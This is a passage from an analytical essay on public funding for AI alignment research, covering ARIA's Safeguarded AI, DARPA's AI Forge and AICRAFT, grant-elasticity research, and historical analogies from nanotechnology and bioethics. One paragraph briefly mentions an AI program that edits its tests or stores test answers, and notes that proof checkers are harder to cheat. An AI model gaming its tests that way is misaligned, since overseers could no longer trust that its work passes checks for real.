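ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the leaders of 22 projects on the programme's mathematical theory. Sixteen work at universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, and the others are independent researchers or belong to small organisations. Only six project titles mention safety or safeguarding. Most of the projects are about branches of logic and mathematics that existed long before the programme, such as category theory and the verification of programs that involve chance. One exception is led by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the learning theory of AI safety. ARIA does not seem to have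 published how many people applied, so the list doesn't show whether there was competition for the money. It does show that one manager with a clear technical plan could find 22 teams, mostly in a part of academia that had paid little attention to alignment.

### How ARIA changed its plan

Dalrymple originally set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for one nonprofit organisation to develop the machine learning part. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says up to five teams would receive money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities without a special project. He told a colleague that he would probably choose none of the teams. The agency's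 technology chief suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

No panel-based agency could easily have changed course so quickly. The decision probably saved money, but it also shows the risk for applicants, who had spent months preparing for a competition that was then cancelled. The cancellation is weak evidence about the applicants' quality, since Dalrymple's reason was that the work had lost value.

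ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for mathematical proof. It then dropped a planned second round of applied projects on physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had stayed as an adviser. Ammann's revised plan for the programme that month, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by helping AI agents write software with proofs that it is secure. Under a call that opened in September 2026, teams build such software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. The programme ends in late 2027.

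These changes took it further from alignment. Its first plan was to limit what a powerful AI system could do, while the new one uses AI to protect everything else. Some of the work still applies to the program that edits its tests. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. A program that stored the answers to the test inputs would fail the proof check. Someone still has to define correct behaviour, and Ammann accepts that as checking becomes automatic, people will need to examine these definitions most carefully. Her plan also depends on reasonably cooperative AI agents, so she lists as an open question how well alignment methods will keep working as AI improves.

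### AI Forge

There is less evidence from the United States. NSF's call on safe learning-enabled systems had its last deadline in January 2024, and it is unclear whether the call has a direct successor. The closest programme is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to AISI. AI Forge differs from the earlier call in purpose and rules, and NSF has not presented it as a continuation.

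DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published on 1 June, names three subjects:

- interpretability, so that the people operating an AI system can understand its decisions and their effects
- control, which means strong evidence that a model stays within limits and that people can audit it
- adversarial robustness, so that a system keeps working when an enemy attacks it

The last of these is a clear departure, because NSF had excluded research on attackers from its 2023 call. Control comes closest to alignment. DARPA wants the research to lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", an aim that none of its main programmes had before 2023.

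Companies and security officials chose the problems. DARPA invited eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other agencies to a workshop, and published 15 research challenges as a result. NSF justifies the programme by arguing that many problems important to national security have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them. The Federation of American Scientists had made a similar argument for public spending on trustworthy AI.

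DARPA's mission alone can't explain why the agency ignored human control of advanced AI before 2023, because by 2026 it could present the subject as a defence problem under the same mission. That case was probably hard to make while military AI systems were narrow.

Only American universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, according to *About AI Forge*, on the website of GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's platform. Each institution can submit one five-page abstract per round. The principal investigator must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Selected teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and a council of government sponsors picks the winners. Projects last 12 months, and those in the first round can receive up to $1.5 million each. On top of that funding, the programme provides cloud computing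 and access to frontier models, which directly addresses one of the main weaknesses of ordinary grants. New rounds should open about every six months.

In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and no awards appear to have become public since. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, put AI Forge at $40 million in a release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first round's per-project limit if none of it went to computing or administration.

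AI Forge will be poor evidence of how many alignment researchers there are, because each university can submit only one abstract. 129 institutions can produce at most 129 applications, whether each has one interested professor or twenty. Administrators must also endorse their university's entry, so they may choose among several teams before any specialist sees the proposals.

### AICRAFT

DARPA has also tried a much smaller scheme, AICRAFT, which lends professional engineers to people already doing alignment research, on the theory that these researchers have more ideas than time to test them. AE Studio, the company that runs it, planned to choose six researchers from those who applied by 27 March 2026. Each would spend about four hours over two weeks directing a team, which would do at least 60 hours of work on the researcher's idea. Each researcher would receive $1,000, and the most promising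 pilot could continue for another three months.

An application takes less than ten minutes and centres on a 500-word abstract. AE Studio wanted risky ideas that applicants' employers and usual funders would not support. The two-week pilots are an inexpensive way to address the shortage of engineers, which larger grants could only partly solve, but they are only long enough to produce a first result. The number of applicants and the pilots' results do not seem to be public.

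Some alignment researchers would refuse on principle to apply to either American programme. When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT online, one reader replied that militaries were the worst possible partners and that aligning AI with their aims would make it more dangerous. Others answered that AICRAFT pays for basic research, and that the military would build AI systems anyway, with less help from people who understood the risks. Both sides may be right about their own concern, since a method that makes a model obey its operators works for any operator. Because of such objections, a defence agency's call for proposals will attract fewer applicants than one from AISI.

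### How many would have applied in 2018

The recent calls differ too much to compare strictly, but the published numbers roughly show demand. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and the European Commission's 2025 topic on assessing general-purpose AI.

| Call | Funder | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Private | nearly 300 | 37 | about 12% |
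| Systemic AI Safety Grants, 2024 | Public | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Public and private | over 800 | 60 | under 8% |
| Assessing general-purpose AI, 2025 | Public | 28 groups | 2 | 7% |

A call for proposals in 2018 might not have attracted 800 applicants, as in 2025. By 2025, ChatGPT had made the problem familiar, private donors had spent years training people, and new organisations such as LawZero had appeared. Some of the research subjects were also new. Bergemann and Morris were already established economists in 2018, but they would have had little reason to model an assistant that learns its user's preferences and remembers past conversations, because hardly anyone used one. ARIA's mathematicians are a better example of unused capacity, since most of their methods would have been available in 2018, although they might not have seen the point of applying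 them to AI.

AISI could narrow the uncertainty by counting how many of its 101 shortlisted proposals had both a lead applicant who held a research post in 2018 and a project that would have been possible with that year's models. The count would give a rough upper limit on how many of these teams an earlier call could have reached. It would leave out people who were interested in 2018 but have since left research.

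Until then, the 2015 competition is the best guide. It covered law and policy as well as technical work, but it shows that a dedicated call could attract hundreds of teams long before ChatGPT. If a public call in 2018 had also drawn 300 applications, and reviewers had found about one in sixteen worth pursuing, half the share AISI did, that would have left 19 projects. At $500,000 each over three years, they would have cost $9.5 million, about 2% of NSF's AI spending in fiscal year 2019. That is about $3 million a year, roughly three times McAleese's guess for all academic sources outside the private donors. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even a quarter as many projects would have been enough for a small programme.

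## Would earlier public money have helped or diluted the field?

A public call in 2018 might have attracted enough good applicants to use about $3 million a year. The effect on the rest of the field is harder to judge. Critics feared that NSF's money would mostly go to people who used the field's name without working on its original problem. That would dilute the field, because the share of it devoted to that problem would shrink as the field grew. Supporters expected enough of the newcomers to work on that problem.

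### The case for early money

University grants mostly produce trained people. An $800,000 grant supports two doctoral students for three years, at about $133,000 per student per year including all costs. An American doctorate takes about five years, so students who started in 2017 would have finished around 2022, shortly before governments began hiring for AI safety. Private donors also supported students, but an NSF call for proposals would have reached professors who had never heard of those donors.

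Some participants in the 2022 debate thought the prestige of federal grants would matter more than the money. Universities count these grants when they decide on tenure, so a grant would let a young professor work on alignment with less risk to her career. Government officials also find it easier to rely on research that outside reviewers have approved.

Agencies also learn from running a programme. An official who has handled two rounds of alignment proposals knows who can review them and how to recognise a weak one. When ministers became interested in 2023, UKRI had no alignment programme to expand. But NSF's temporary staff leave after a few years, so the agency would have kept what they had learned only if it had opened calls for proposals regularly.

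### The case against it

If NSF had offered $10 million for "AI safety" in 2016, it would have had to rely on reviewers from verification, robotics and fairness. Few professors knew the alignment literature, and many who did would have applied for the money, which would have barred them from reviewing their competitors. A robotics professor could have added two sentences about unintended goals to a proposal on avoiding collisions, and the reviewers would have recognised good engineering and recommended it. Nobody would have acted dishonestly, but after five years most people with AI safety grants might have been working on collision avoidance, and officials who wanted advice on AI safety would have turned to them.

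Early funding could also commit a field to a poor approach. One participant in the 2022 debate imagined that researchers outside the mainstream would find a better approach a year later, and that universities starting with it would solve the problem two years faster. If early grants had already tied universities to the older approach, the solution would arrive a year later than it could have. The participant put the chance of something like this at 6% or more. At 6%, the expected delay is about three weeks, so early funding would be worthwhile if it saved slightly more than that in the other 94% of cases. At 50%, it would have to save a year in the other cases.

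Habryka's worry about a race to advanced AI is harder to quantify. He thought it plausible that even Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done harm by making such a race more likely. But NSF would have added little to the prestige of advanced AI, because by 2016 Google already owned DeepMind and OpenAI had started with pledges of $1 billion, a hundred times the size of this hypothetical programme.

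A more serious concern is that some alignment research makes AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They meant it partly as a step towards safe AI, and OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. Public grants might have produced more such methods sooner, which people who think ChatGPT started a dangerous race would consider harmful.

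### The price of a new subject

Both sides assumed that money changes what scientists study. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this with data from the National Institutes of Health. Most applicants there choose their own subjects, but the agency also issues targeted calls for research on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse. These calls are typically worth $2 million to $3 million.

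The first of two tests in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) was whether scientists who won funding did research they would not otherwise have done. Winners may be better scientists, so Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

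In the second test, Myers estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. He knew how much each call offered, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the call's subject, and who had applied. Suppose one call offers $2 million for research a scientist already does, and another offers $3 million for unfamiliar research. If she has the same chance of winning either and applies only for the first, the extra $1 million is apparently not enough to make her change. From many real decisions, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing her research by 30%. Shifts of that size are common in his data.

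Scientists' closeness to a call's subject affected whether they applied much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

If it takes $4 million to shift one scientist's research by 30%, NSF's $20 million call for safe learning-enabled systems would have shifted five scientists by that much. A small NSF grant of $500,000 is an eighth of that amount. On these figures, a call mostly attracts researchers who already work in related areas, which fits the number of robotics and vehicle projects that NSF funded in 2023. Researchers are also tempted to relabel their existing work, because rewriting an abstract is much easier than changing a research programme.

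But changing subject probably costs less in computer science. A biologist who switches may need new equipment, samples and years of training, while many machine learning researchers took up deep learning within a few years of 2012. The $4 million is also an estimate for typical scientists, and those who find a new subject fascinating will move for less. AISI attracted economists to alignment with grants that averaged £450,000.

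Students cost even less to recruit, because they have little earlier work to abandon. At $133,000 per student per year, $4 million would pay for six five-year doctorates. An agency trying to build an alignment field could therefore have got more from funding new researchers than from persuading established ones to switch. It would have needed to keep paying, since Myers found that the effects of a single grant wear off.

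Myers's results are also some evidence against the fear that a dedicated call would mainly attract weak researchers, though a productive researcher can still relabel her work. In an early version of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked about equal. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), concludes that targeted grants may attract scientists productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

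### What happened to nanotechnology

Habryka gave nanotechnology as an example of a field that public money had derailed. Eric Drexler, who later wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* with support from Bostrom's European grant, had popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed tiny machines, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that the molecules bonded where a designer wanted. Many assemblers working together could build large objects, a process he called molecular manufacturing.

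Chemists already had a simpler method, self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and settle into stable patterns. The main limit of simple self-assembly, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), is that it cannot correct errors. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong place, a structure of a million parts would be perfect about 37% of the time, but one of ten million parts would be perfect only once in about 22,000 attempts. Drexler and his supporters argued that machines could place the parts much more accurately.

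The US government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across its agencies. A 2003 law authorised $3.7 billion for this research, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in products like stain-free trousers. But according to *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a study for Open Philanthropy, the initiative sidelined his ideas in favour of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is this kind of work.

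It is hard to put most of the blame on public money for what looks like a clear case of dilution. Drexler complained in *Dear Mr. President* that interest in other topics had "diverted resources into short-term efforts", but his proposal never attracted much funding or scientific attention, so the initiative had little to divert. He published his first paper on the subject in 1981, which gave the proposal nearly twenty years to attract laboratories before the initiative existed.

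Many scientists also doubted that assemblers could work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, argued that they would need "fingers" to hold individual atoms, and that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky. He and Drexler argued this point in print in *Drexler Smalley Debate*. Drexler answered that his machines, like enzymes, neither had nor needed such fingers.

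Public money may have made the dispute worse. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, claims that Smalley attacked the idea because a frightening article in *Wired* had put government funding at risk. Foresight was not neutral, but the motive is believable because scientists who depend on a large public programme have reason to distance it from a colleague whose ideas alarm people.

A change in the wording of the 2003 law also disadvantaged Drexler. According to *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), an article sympathetic to his ideas, the House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law instead requested a study of "molecular self-assembly", which was already known to be possible. The National Research Council's committee considered the feasibility of molecular manufacturing anyway. It wrote that Drexler's arguments used accepted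 science but did not yet amount to a research plan, and that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate his machines would be. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

Drexler's supporters cited that recommendation when blaming the lack of experiments on a lack of money. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* doubted that money was the reason. Muehlhauser suggests that the field's advocates may have hurt themselves by courting the public before doing much technical work and by dismissing the chemists whose help they needed, though he is very unsure how much this mattered. Scientific doubt probably did the most to push molecular manufacturing aside. The initiative then gave its name and money to other research, which made the idea harder to revive.

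Alignment was in a similar position in 2016. Its advocates had a popular book and arguments about machines that nobody could build, but few experiments. A large sum for "AI safety" would probably have gone mostly to neighbouring subjects, as the nanotechnology money did. But unlike molecular manufacturing, alignment soon had something to study. Even a diluted field would have had language models to experiment on by about 2020.

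### Bioethics and computer security

Bioethics is a more encouraging example. Until the 1960s, American doctors largely decided questions of medical ethics themselves. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and philosophers and theologians began working on them full-time. Private foundations paid for much of this work, with help from federal agencies such as the National Endowment for the Humanities. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics.

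The new centres trained people quickly. Within three years of its creation in 1971, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Bioethicists were available when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

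This supports the case for early public money, though the funders were lucky that officials wanted advice just as the field was ready to give it, and private money paid for a large part of the work. Bioethics also shows that a field can get locked into its early ideas. Its first textbook principles became the standard way to teach the subject, and early laws and court decisions still have disproportionate influence. Many doctors disliked the result, and people still argue about whether it was an improvement.

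Governments contributed more to academic computer security. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid for some of its founding research, including David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model of how a computer can keep secret files from people without clearance. The model suited the military but left out much of what businesses needed. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson pointed out that companies often worry more about unauthorised changes to their data than about who can read it. A bank, for example, is usually in more danger from a clerk who can alter accounts than from one who can only read them.

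Military funding therefore narrowed the early field, but not permanently, probably in part because researchers had other sources of money. NSF supported Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 work on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Alignment researchers also had several private donors by 2016, so those who thought NSF was funding the wrong approach could have applied elsewhere.

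### The disinformation grants

A public programme would also have depended on politics. In 2022 Dori-Hacohen held up NSF's disinformation grants as a model for alignment. On 18 April 2025, under a new administration, NSF announced a change in its priorities. Its *Updates on priorities* (2025) rules out support for research on combating misinformation or disinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' freedom of speech. NSF terminated existing awards on the subject and did not allow researchers to appeal.

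Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation deepfakes and STEM education* reported that NSF had cancelled around 430 grants worth about $328 million. Nearly two dozen of the cancelled projects concerned disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, or CyberCorps, a scholarship programme in computer security. Education Week (2025) reported that NSF told its staff to check all new proposals against its priorities, and later told them to pause all new awards.

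Most of the grants Dori-Hacohen cited had probably ended by then, because the programme was meant to produce results within three years. On 23 June 2025 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction, and NSF reinstated some of the terminated awards. It is unclear how many of those were about disinformation.

Some grants may have been cut because of a single word. Zimmer and Miller (2025) report that Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for helping people understand AI. She had thought the grant was "totally safe" and received no explanation, but suspected that NSF had objected to the word "misinformation" in the abstract. An alignment programme that mixed technical research with work on bias or online falsehoods, as the Berkeley workshop's proposal did, would have run a similar risk. Even "safety" fell out of favour in 2025, when the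 British and American governments removed it from the names of their AI safety institutes.

The 2025 cuts at NSF show why a field shouldn't depend on one government, but they are a weak reason to have refused public money in 2016. NSF would have funded alignment for nine years before the cuts, and students trained in that time would have kept their skills even if their grants were later cancelled. NSF also still lists AI among the administration's priorities, so it might have spared a technical programme. Private money was no safer, since FTX's grantees lost funding when the company collapsed in 2022.

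### Ten million dollars a year from 2016

A simple calculation shows how much these arguments matter. Suppose NSF had spent $10 million a year on "AI safety" from 2016, and a share r of that money had paid for research relevant to alignment. Suppose also that the programme had cost the existing field a fraction d of its useful work, perhaps because researchers spent time on applications or changed their projects to please reviewers. If B is the field's own budget in millions of dollars, then:

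net gain = 10r − dB

A low value for r is 10%, since two of the 11 projects in NSF's first round in 2023 came close to alignment and both probably covered other subjects. A high value is 50%, which would have required a narrow call for proposals and reviewers who knew the field. The 2018 estimate of $3 million a year in good projects falls between the two. The table uses budgets from AI Impacts and McAleese and counts all donor money as spent on relevant research, which is a generous assumption.

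| Year | Field's budget | Relevant research added if r is 10% | Relevant research added if r is 50% | Relevant share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 15% | 76% | 46% to 70% |
| 2017 | about $9 million | 11% | 56% | 53% to 74% |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 2.5% | 12.5% | 82% to 90% |

On the low assumption, both sides of the 2022 debate would have been right about 2016, because more than half of the money spent on "AI safety" would have gone to other subjects, but relevant research would still have grown by 15%. At $133,000 per student, the relevant part of the programme would have supported seven or eight doctoral students on the low assumption and about 37 on the high one. Either number would have been noticeable in a field of only about 110 researchers by Leech's later count.

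The timing matters as much as r does. In 2016 NSF would have outspent the field's donors combined, so that is when its money could have done the most good and had the most influence over what "AI safety" meant. By 2019 the same $10 million would have been a quarter of what donors spent, and even on the high assumption it would have added an eighth to the relevant research. Larks's argument from abundant private money is therefore much stronger for later years.

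The percentages in the two middle columns also show how large d would have to be to cancel the gain. If the programme had reduced existing researchers' useful work by a tenth, it would still have produced a net gain in 2016 and 2017, even on the low assumption. In 2019 it would have produced a net loss on the low assumption and a small net gain on the high one.

The answer therefore depends on the value assumed for d, the damage to existing work. If d is zero, any relevant research makes the programme a gain for the field, and r determines only the size of that gain. Time spent on applications can't make d very large, because applying would have been voluntary and a $10 million programme could have occupied only a small part of a $40 million field. For d to be large, the newcomers would have had to change what everyone else did, for example by persuading donors that the problem was already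 well funded or by drawing the best students into easier subjects.

Nobody has measured d. Habryka's acquaintances who regretted taking government money are evidence that d was above zero for some people. But they had chosen to apply, and researchers who stayed with private donors would have avoided most of that harm. Nanotechnology is the best example of newcomers taking over a field's name, but even there the original research had attracted little money before they arrived. These cases make a d above 15% look unlikely for 2016, so a programme that started then would probably have helped, even if most of its grants had gone to robots and self-driving cars.
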